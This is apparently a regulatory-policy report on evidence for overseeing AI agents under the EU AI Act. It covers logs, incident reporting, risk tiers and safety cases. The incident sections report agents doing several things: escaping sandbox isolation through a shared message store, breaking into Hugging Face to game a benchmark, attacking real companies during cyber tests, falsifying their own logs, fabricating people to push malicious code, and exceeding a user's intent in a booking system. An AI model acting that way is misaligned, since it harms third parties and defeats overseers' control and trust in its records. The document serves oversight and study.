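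The most important finding for a regulator is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Users' trust, their projects and the software around the model were also changing. A regulator that reassessed agents only after a model release would have missed these gradual changes. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so a change in a measure like this may also reflect a change in who uses the agent.

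People can change how they use an agent just as quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in running software can do immediate damage, so use shifted towards riskier work without anyone declaring a new purpose. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. One prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

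That study covers only sessions in which a person takes part. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves out a substantial share of activity. It would leave out most of the purchasing agent's activity, because the agent works through C's mailbox without anyone typing instructions.

The API data have other gaps. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so if a fraudster sent five invoices and the purchasing agent handled each in a separate run, A might see five ordinary payments. A also can't see an approval step in C's accounting software, or tell whether a payment was real or part of a simulation. Many of the riskiest actions in Anthropic's sample seemed to be security tests. Anthropic's analysis also drops groups of actions that involve too few customers, which could hide a dangerous use that only a handful of companies have adopted.

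### What developers publish

Surveys of products cover more companies but in less depth. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents and wrote to their developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

The developers may have run tests and kept the results private. But C, which has to choose between B's agent and a competitor's, can't tell a developer that tested its agent from one that didn't. The index is most useful to a regulator as a list of questions to send developers, starting with the ones they left unanswered. It can't show how customers configure the agents, and its entries go out of date with each new version of an agent.

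### Logs, identifiers and registers

The logs at B and C are much more detailed. They could show that the agent opened an email at 10:02, changed a supplier's bank details a few seconds later and then paid 4,000 euros into the new account. An investigator can work out from that sequence which check was missing.

An agent must not be able to alter its own log. In the OpenAI incident described below, some agents developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI SAFETY* that about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. They propose a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and never writes anything where the agent could read it. For the purchasing agent, the bank's payment records already serve part of this purpose.

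An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests that lets the recipient recognise that software is acting, and for whom. Anthropic notes that Chan and colleagues assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in 2024 as ways to make agents more visible. A payment service that would otherwise see only 800 companies paying invoices could use identifiers to recognise that they all use B's agent, and hold their payments if one forged email starts to work on all of them. But a fraudster would leave the identifier off his own agent or copy someone else's, so the code needs a digital signature that others can check.

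A register would list agents and the companies responsible for them. B could register its product once and report every quarter how many customers use it, with which tools and up to what payment limits. Registering every copy would be unworkable, since C can start a second copy within minutes. A regulator could draw its samples from the register.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need more than occasional checks to oversee agents and step in when necessary. Getting data more regularly would help, provided the regulator has staff to read it.

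### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to object to handing over logs. C's log contains bank details and emails from people who never agreed to a regulator reading them. It also contains the prices C pays, which would be useful to its competitors. A's usage data could reveal who its customers are, and B's tool settings could reveal how its product works. A central store of such logs would also be an attractive target for thieves.

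For most purposes, however, a regulator needs only totals. It could ask B how often the agent changed a supplier's bank details and then paid into the new account within a day. B would run the count on its own computers and send back one number. Anthropic's studies suggest that this is practical even when nobody at the company is allowed to read the records.

Lu and Bengio want countries to collect such evidence in a common format, so that trusted organisations can combine it in anonymised and aggregated form. They argue that no single company or country sees enough failures and near misses to recognise every new risk. How to anonymise the data well enough is still an open research question.

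Totals can also hide the most important cases. Suppose that, to protect customers' identities, B reports only settings that at least ten customers share. Four customers with no payment limit would be left out of the report. B could include them in a category called "other" and state the highest limit in that category. The regulator should also check some of B's counts against the original records, on B's premises, because B has an interest in reporting low numbers.

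After a serious incident, investigators need the full record, not just totals. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, which weakens the case for refusing access altogether.

### Use inside the laboratories

AI companies also use their own models as agents, including unreleased ones. In May 2026, METR published a report on the risks of this use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or hiding what they had done.

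A company's internal use of its agents can warn a regulator of risks before any customer has the model. But the users are mostly experts, and the safeguards may differ from those that customers get. The company knows far more than outsiders about what its agents did, but even it may not know everything. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents. Uuk notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

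### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. The agents were required to work separately, and many were not allowed to use the internet. That month, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet.

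OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The company's technical report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. The managers who handled the later alerts didn't know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the test could continue.
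- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July.

The next day, agents built a new message board and found another way to the internet. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and obtained passwords and other credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code. According to Lu and Bengio, around 1,200 agents shared over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents helped to attack Hugging Face, but some refused to join in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It linked this activity to the break-in the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

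The agents were trying to pass a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They had found a shortcut to the answers but expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to make the answers look legitimate, and had no interest in harming the company. In fact, the program checked only whether the answer was correct, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

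OpenAI blames both its models and its own procedures. The models cheated, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The company hadn't applied its customer safeguards to the test and hadn't escalated the early warnings. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

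METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Their investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That period excludes the first message board and the alert of 27 June. A regulator should set the period itself, because the decisions that could have prevented an incident often come before the damage.

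### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the test environment.

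The three models reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
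- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic concluded at the time that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe everything was simulated.

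Anthropic later revised both the number of incidents and the cause. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found transcripts that the first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

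In its fuller assessment, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, because in most reruns it carried on with the attack.

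Anthropic now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. A regulator that closed its inquiry after the July report would have had the wrong count and an explanation that was too favorable to the models. METR's own investigation goes further than its work at OpenAI because METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

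### Meta, Google and the British testers

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems and attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

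A misconfiguration let these models reach the internet, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked real companies. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to get closer to an answer.

The case at Britain's AISI was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI, the team then found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

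That agent, which ran on Mythos 5, invented people to support its proposal and kept pressing the project's maintainer even after someone had identified the harmful code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. In an exercise with seven models, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI remains uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

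All of these cases happened during cybersecurity tests, but Lu and Bengio also recount one from ordinary use, in which nobody had told the agent to attack anything. An Australian was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list. The harm was small, but the agent couldn't undo the removal when the user told it to.

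### What an incident count can prove

Most of these incidents became public within about two months, although they had happened over a longer period.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026, with first signs in May | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 30 July |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | Early August |
| Meta | By early August | 6 August |
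| Google | May | September |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | September |

Disclosures rose suddenly in the summer, but much of the increase came from companies searching old records after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator therefore can't tell from a rising count alone whether agents have become more dangerous or people have started looking for incidents.

Public databases also add errors. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same event at Meta, so anyone counting entries would probably count it twice. The entries also disagree about harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

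Turning counts into rates is even harder, because the result depends on what one divides by.

| Count | Divided by | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in Anthropic's first search | 141,006 test runs | 2.1 |
| 6 runs in the same incidents | 141,006 test runs | 4.3 |
| 4 incidents in Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| 10 runs with unauthorised actions at AISI | 122 test runs | 8,200 |

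These figures come from runs in which the models had instructions to attack something and operated without the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be much lower, although ordinary use also involves far more runs.

The rate of 2.1 per 100,000 isn't a good estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Anthropic searched the runs in which internet access was possible, but many of them may have had no open connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 runs had one, six runs would be a rate of 600 per 100,000. AISI's rate is much higher partly because all its agents had internet access by design, and partly because it also counted unauthorised actions that failed, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

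Chance adds more uncertainty. Finding three incidents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, but that range assumes the incidents are independent, and Anthropic's weren't. All four happened in environments from the same partner, and four of the first six runs attacked the same company. One configuration error, repeated across tests, could explain why the models had internet access in every case.

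A search may miss some incidents, so the true number is the number found divided by the share the search detects. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, which would make that share 75%. The wider search found nothing new, so few similar cases may be left in those records. However, Claude did much of the reading, and one of Anthropic's automated monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Two searches that rely on similar AI reviewers could therefore overlook the same case.

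A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible. After the July 2026 incident, a provider can no longer assume that agents in separate sandboxes will stay separate. Incidents also give testers new scenarios. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, in which that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates may not match real-world behaviour, but they compare models under the same conditions, so a regulator can learn more from them than from the rate of 2.1 per 100,000.

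### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires A to report only serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report.

| Consequence | First report within |
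|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

After the first report, the provider has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For high-risk systems, Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report an incident in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. B's ordinary purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so B doesn't have to report incidents under Article 73. If a forged email worked on all 800 copies, the AI Office might learn of it late or from press reports.

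The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. But the company had known since 5 July that agents had taken over part of its own systems. If that already counted as a serious breach, the deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the break-in began. It is debatable whether the takeover counted and how far the exemption for research extends. The AI Office could settle at least the first question by stating that an attack on the provider's own computers also counts.

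A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a company never discovers. Anthropic found its first three only because it searched for them, months after the earliest had happened. A duty to report therefore works best together with a duty to search, for example by reviewing a sample of test records every month.

*Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins for months. This public silence doesn't show whether Google had informed any authority. Earlier public disclosure could have let other companies that tested their models with Irregular check their own set-ups sooner.

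### The case for reporting near misses

In a near miss, something dangerous happens but causes no serious harm, often by luck. AISI's tests produced several, since all the attacks on real people and projects failed. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, was another. The Code asks for data on near misses mainly as background to a serious incident, so a company that has had only near misses may not have to report anything.

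The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would collect even less information. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened during tests, so the bill would probably have covered none of them.

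Near misses are valuable partly because there are more of them than serious incidents. In the event tree for the purchasing agent, about 100 harmful chains begin each year, and only two cause irreversible harm. Suppose fraudsters make twice as many attempts. A regulator that receives reports only of irreversible harm would expect four cases instead of two. But there would be a 14% chance of four or more cases in a year even if nothing had changed, so the regulator couldn't be sure that anything had. If it received reports of all harmful chains, it would see them rise from about 100 to 200, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

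Companies can object that they would have to report thousands of trivial events, and that the AI Office has too few people to read them. They may also fear that honest reports will lead to fines. Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily searching its own records. If regulators punished companies for reporting what such searches find, companies might stop searching.

A short list of triggers would deal with the first objection. Providers could report at once if an agent gains access it wasn't meant to have, disables a safeguard or hides its actions, even if no one is harmed. A quarterly total would be enough for everything else. Answering the second objection would require some protection for companies that report promptly, but not for those that conceal a near miss. European aviation law already combines a duty to report dangerous occurrences with limits on using those reports against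 the staff who file them.

Such a rule might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, and the AI Office, which would have had less information, might have reached the same judgement. But a second report on 5 July, about the same agents and the same software store, would have been much harder to dismiss.

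## Turning the evidence into a regulatory decision

Test results, risk models and records from use often disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent accepted 2% of the forged invoices in a test, and that the risk model assumes fraudsters send B's customers 4,000 forgeries a year. The expected number of forgeries paid is then about 80 a year, but the customers reported only 20.

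The right decision depends on why the figures differ, so a regulator shouldn't just pick a number between them. One possible reason is that customers overlook most of the fraud. A real supplier who hasn't been paid usually complains within weeks, so the regulator can look for such complaints. If there are few, either fraudsters send fewer forgeries than assumed in the model, or their forgeries are clumsier than the ones in the test. Losses are low in both cases, but they could quadruple once fraudsters try harder. The regulator could then sensibly find that the agent does little harm now but has a weakness that B should fix soon.

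### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is too thin for a finding, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. For example, 300 test runs without a failure are compatible with any failure rate up to 1%. A company that had to show the rate was below 0.1% would fail, and so would a regulator that had to show it was above 0.1%.

Under the AI Act, the burden depends on the decision:

- Before A releases a model with systemic risk, A has to assess and reduce that risk. If A has signed the Code of Practice, it also has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.
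- Before the Commission orders A to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation has to raise a serious and substantiated concern.
- Before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it has to show that the use is at least as risky as those already listed.
- Before B sells its ordinary purchasing agent, nobody has to show that the agent is safe.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that A complies with the Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that haven't signed can comply in other ways, but the Commission also uses the Code to judge those alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

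### How a provider judges its own risk

The Code's acceptance step has three parts. First, A defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though A may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of harm. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For cyber offence, the tiers might be finding known flaws, breaking into a small company's simulated network, and breaking into a well-defended one.

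Next, A compares its model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, safeguards that people get around or switch off, and errors in the assessment, such as tests that don't bring out everything the model can do.

The Code doesn't specify how to add these allowances up, and the method can decide the outcome. Suppose a tier starts at a 50% success rate, and A's model scores 30%. A allows 8 percentage points for weak elicitation, 8 for later improvement and 6 for random error. Adding them gives 30 + 8 + 8 + 6 = 52%, so A should treat the tier as reached. If A instead combined the three as independent random errors, the margin would be

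√(8² + 8² + 6²) ≈ 13 points,

and the model would stay below the tier at 43%. Simple addition is the better choice here, because weak elicitation and later improvement both mean that the score is too low, so they don't cancel out.

Finally, A decides whether to proceed. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it has to add safeguards or restrict the model, and then assess the risks again. A explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, including the margin and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

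Reaching a high tier doesn't necessarily stop a release. METR's template for providers, *Safety Security Framework*, defines an "unacceptable" tier as one at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. A provider can therefore still release a model that reaches this tier if it considers its safeguards adequate.

### What the AI Office can check

A makes most of the important choices, and the AI Office can check how A made them.

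| Step | What A chooses | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Which abilities count, and where each tier starts | Whether the tiers are measurable, and whether A moved one shortly before a release |
| Safety margin | Its size and how to calculate it | Whether it covers all three kinds of uncertainty, and how wrong A's past assessments were |
| Safeguards | Which ones to use at each tier | Whether they exist and withstand attacks |
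| Justification | The argument and the evidence | Whether the test records support it |
| Decision | Who makes it | Whether A followed its own rules |

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which contains the tiers, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a changelog that gives the reasons for it. The report on the model must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. It should do so routinely, because five samples have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing a fault that affects one run in 20.

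The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for these assignments, which the AI Office could use to find out whether the people who vouched for A's safeguards were also the ones who wanted to release the model.

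The AI Office can't tell from any of this whether A's tiers are in the right place. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office enforces rules whose central terms providers still partly define. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. GovAI found a similar problem with evaluations of biological risks, which are hard to compare because providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much.

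Disclosure would help most if the AI Office used it to compare providers. If one provider's highest cyber tier starts at a level where two competitors already restrict access, the office can ask that provider to explain the difference. But comparison doesn't help if all the providers are too lenient. The office would then need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, which the Code doesn't provide.

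### The yearly review of prohibited and high-risk uses

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by whether their use belongs on the list of prohibited practices or the list of high-risk uses. The Commission must review both lists every year, using a method that the AI Office develops. The Commission published the first review in May 2026 as the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (Council document ST 9543/26).

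The method starts with legal criteria. A new prohibition may be justified if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, the list of prohibited practices doesn't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. Only legislators can add a prohibition. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself under Article 7, but only if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. A technology's novelty and public concern about it are not enough.

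The Commission then collected evidence from three sources:

- **Member states.** Most of those that took part saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many said the same about the high-risk list. They considered it too early to judge rules that had only just started to apply or didn't apply yet.
- **A public consultation.** It drew 547 responses in the summer of 2025. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list.
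- **Incident reports.** The Commission sorted 3,791 entries from the OECD's incident monitor, dated January 2024 to May 2025. It examined about 30% of them in more detail.

The review found one potential gap, for AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. It recommended monitoring other uses, including therapy chatbots and debt collection. Less than six weeks later, the Council gave final approval to amendments that ban AI-generated intimate images made without consent, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). Negotiations on the amendments were already under way when the review came out, so the review probably wasn't the main cause of the ban.

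The method is transparent, but it favours leaving the lists as they are. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list. It also set aside reports of purely hypothetical harm. This makes sense for common harms but could exclude a rare, severe harm until it happens.

The review doesn't discuss AI agents. Its incident data end before the break-ins of 2026, and its categories sort incidents by the legal provision that might apply, not by whether a system acted through tools. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission considered other EU laws sufficient for now. Agents still aren't exempt from the existing lists. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation apply to them, and developers may need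 to build in safeguards to comply. For the next review, the Commission could record which incidents involved an agent and what tools and permissions the agent had.

### Article 7 and the purchasing agent

Article 7(2) lists the factors the Commission must weigh when it compares a new use with those already on the high-risk list. Some of the most relevant factors support adding the purchasing agent to the list, but others don't.

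| Factor | Purchasing agent | Does it suggest high risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Restocking a warehouse and paying invoices | No |
| Extent of use | 800 customers | Slightly |
| Data | Mostly prices, orders and business bank details | Slightly |
| Harm so far | Companies have lost money | Slightly |
| Possible harm | 16 million euros if one trick works on every copy | Yes, but the loss is financial |
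| Autonomy and human override | Nobody checks most payments beforehand | Yes |
| Reversibility | C often can't recover a payment | Yes |

The factors most typical of agents, autonomy and irreversible actions, suggest a high risk. But ordinary purchasing isn't in any of the eight areas, and a company's financial loss is hard to equate with harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission therefore couldn't add the agent to the list under Article 7. Legislators would have to add a new area, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

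The answer could change if C let the agent pursue households for unpaid bills. Stakeholders proposed listing debt collection as high-risk, and the Commission accepts that it could fall under the existing areas of essential services or justice. An agent that wrongly pressed a family to pay could also cause harm beyond financial loss. The Commission would still need evidence that the risk matched that of the listed uses, and so far it has only promised to monitor such systems.

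### Three ways to decide

A regulator could base its decision on a numerical limit on expected harm, a capability threshold, or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

A numerical limit is the easiest to apply. Suppose the limit on expected loss is 100,000 euros a year for all of B's customers together. In the event tree, their agents cause two irreversible harms a year at 4,000 euros each, so the expected loss is 8,000 euros and the agent passes. But the plausible range ran from 0.045 to 88 harms, or from 180 to 352,000 euros, so the agent would fail near the top of it. The estimate also leaves out the forged email that works on all 800 copies. Before such an attack has happened, nobody can tell whether its yearly chance is 1%, which would add 160,000 euros to the expected loss and break the limit on its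 own, or 0.1%, which would add only 16,000.

A capability threshold requires only test results, so a regulator can apply it before a model has caused any harm. But the result depends on whether testers count the tasks a model solves reliably or those it solves at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved 21% of METR's tasks longer than eight hours and solved 74% at least once, so it would exceed a 50% threshold only on the second count. A capability threshold also doesn't account for C's payment limits.

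A safety case can combine both kinds of evidence with facts about the setting. B might claim that a fraud against C can cost at most 10,000 euros before someone stops it, and support the claim as follows:

1. The software refuses to send more than 10,000 euros a day. B's evidence is the code and a test in which the agent tried to exceed the limit.
2. The agent can't change the limit. B's evidence is a list of the agent's permissions and an attempted break-in by outside testers.
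3. C's staff check each evening's payments the next working morning and can block further ones. C's evidence is its own records.

This argument doesn't depend on how often a forged email fools A's model, so it could still hold if the model changed. But it has a gap, because nobody checks payments at the weekend. A fraud that started on Friday could cost 30,000 euros by Monday morning. B could fix this by blocking payments at weekends or by changing the claim.

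Safety cases can also be badly flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A provider that wants to release its model faces a similar temptation to assume the model is safe. The regulator should therefore assign someone to look for gaps in the provider's argument.

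| Method | What it needs | How it fails when evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Frequencies and the size of losses | The range includes both a pass and a fail |
| Capability threshold | Good elicitation and a test that isn't too easy | A weak test makes the model look safe |
| Safety case | Evidence for each claim, and a critical reviewer | Untested assumptions fill the gaps |

The Code combines elements of all three. Its tiers are capability thresholds, a provider may add estimates of harm, and the written justification resembles a safety case. This combination seems sensible for agents. A regulator could set a numerical limit for frequent, recoverable losses and use a capability threshold to decide which models need closer examination. It should require a safety case for the models and agents that could do the most damage, because it can spot a missing argument more easily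 than a wrong probability.

### From more information to a recall

If the case for safety isn't good enough, the regulator has several options.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | Effect on the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for more information | One missing fact could change the decision | The agent keeps running while A or B answers |
| Further safeguards | The regulator knows the weakness and how to fix it | A trains its model to resist forged emails |
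| Restriction | The risk depends on who uses the model or how | A offers the model only to vetted companies |
| Withdrawal | New users would add too much risk | A stops offering the model to new customers |
| Recall | Existing use is too dangerous to continue | B has to switch all 800 copies to another model or shut them down |

Before the Commission orders a measure, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding, as Cornelißen explains. This could be faster and more precise than an order, because A knows which changes would work. But A also has a reason to offer the least demanding commitment that ends the dialogue, so the Commission should ask how anyone will measure whether the commitment worked.

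### Limits on the agent's setting

Withdrawing A's model would be an excessive response to a missing payment limit. Cheaper measures could change what the agent is able to do:

- **Tools.** B could remove instant transfers and leave ordinary ones. The measure fails if C can connect the tool again itself.
- **Spending.** B could add daily limits for each customer and for each new bank account to the existing limit on single invoices.
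- **Irreversible actions.** The software could hold every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours. This helps only if someone looks at the payments during that time.

Permissions can also change while the agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a permission that was appropriate at the start of a task may become inappropriate as the agent acts and its surroundings change. The purchasing agent could lose permission to pay a supplier as soon as it reads an email with new bank details, and regain it once a member of staff confirms the details by phone. According to AI Agent Store, Singapore's financial regulator has published an industry paper that proposes safeguards that apply while financial agents are running.

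Such limits would be hard for a regulator to order. The AI Office's powers over A don't cover B's and C's payment settings, and national authorities have little power under the Act to demand a limit from B, because the purchasing agent isn't high-risk. The Code mentions licences and usage restrictions as ways for a provider to restrict a model, so A could allow payment tools only in software with a daily limit. But A can't see C's settings and would have to rely on B's word.

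Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose authorising tasks by risk through contract law rather than a regulator's licence. Under their "traffic light" system, each company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent and display it as a colour for people and as verifiable data for software. C could signal that its agent may order goods but not agree to special conditions. A supplier who ignored the signal couldn't hold C to a deal that included such conditions. They also want the law to list transactions, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above roughly 1 million euros, that agents may not conclude or may conclude only with extra safeguards.

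The proposal would protect C against suppliers who take advantage of a confused agent. It would do much less against a fraudster, who wants the money and doesn't care whether the contract is valid. It could also leave C worse off in one respect, because limits that C sets internally but doesn't display wouldn't bind a supplier unless the supplier knew or should have known about them. C would therefore need to update the displayed grade whenever it changed the agent's permissions.

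Hacker and Holweg see no urgent need for a new legal category for agents. For agents in high-risk uses, they recommend minimum intervals for human review and a duty to document the results. Those requirements would also be useful for the purchasing agent, but they would not cover it.

### Blocking too much and allowing too much

A regulator can err by blocking a safe agent or allowing a dangerous one. Suppose, with illustrative costs, that the AI Office suspects one forged email could defeat all 800 copies of the purchasing agent. An attack would cost 16 million euros. Suspending the agent for a month would cost B's customers 500 euros each in extra work, or 400,000 euros in total. The office could instead limit each copy's payments to new bank accounts to 4,000 euros a day. This would cost each customer 50 euros in delays, or 40,000 euros in total, and would reduce the loss from an attack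 to 3.2 million euros if someone stops it after the first day.

| Decision | Expected cost if the chance of an attack that month is 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow without changes | 16,000 euros | 320,000 euros | 3,200,000 euros |
| Limit payments to new accounts | 43,200 euros | 104,000 euros | 680,000 euros |
| Suspend | 400,000 euros | 400,000 euros | 400,000 euros |

The limit has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.3% and 11%, so the regulator can choose it without knowing the probability precisely. If the regulator could only allow or suspend the agent, the decision would depend on whether the probability was above or below 2.5%, and the evidence is far too imprecise to establish that.

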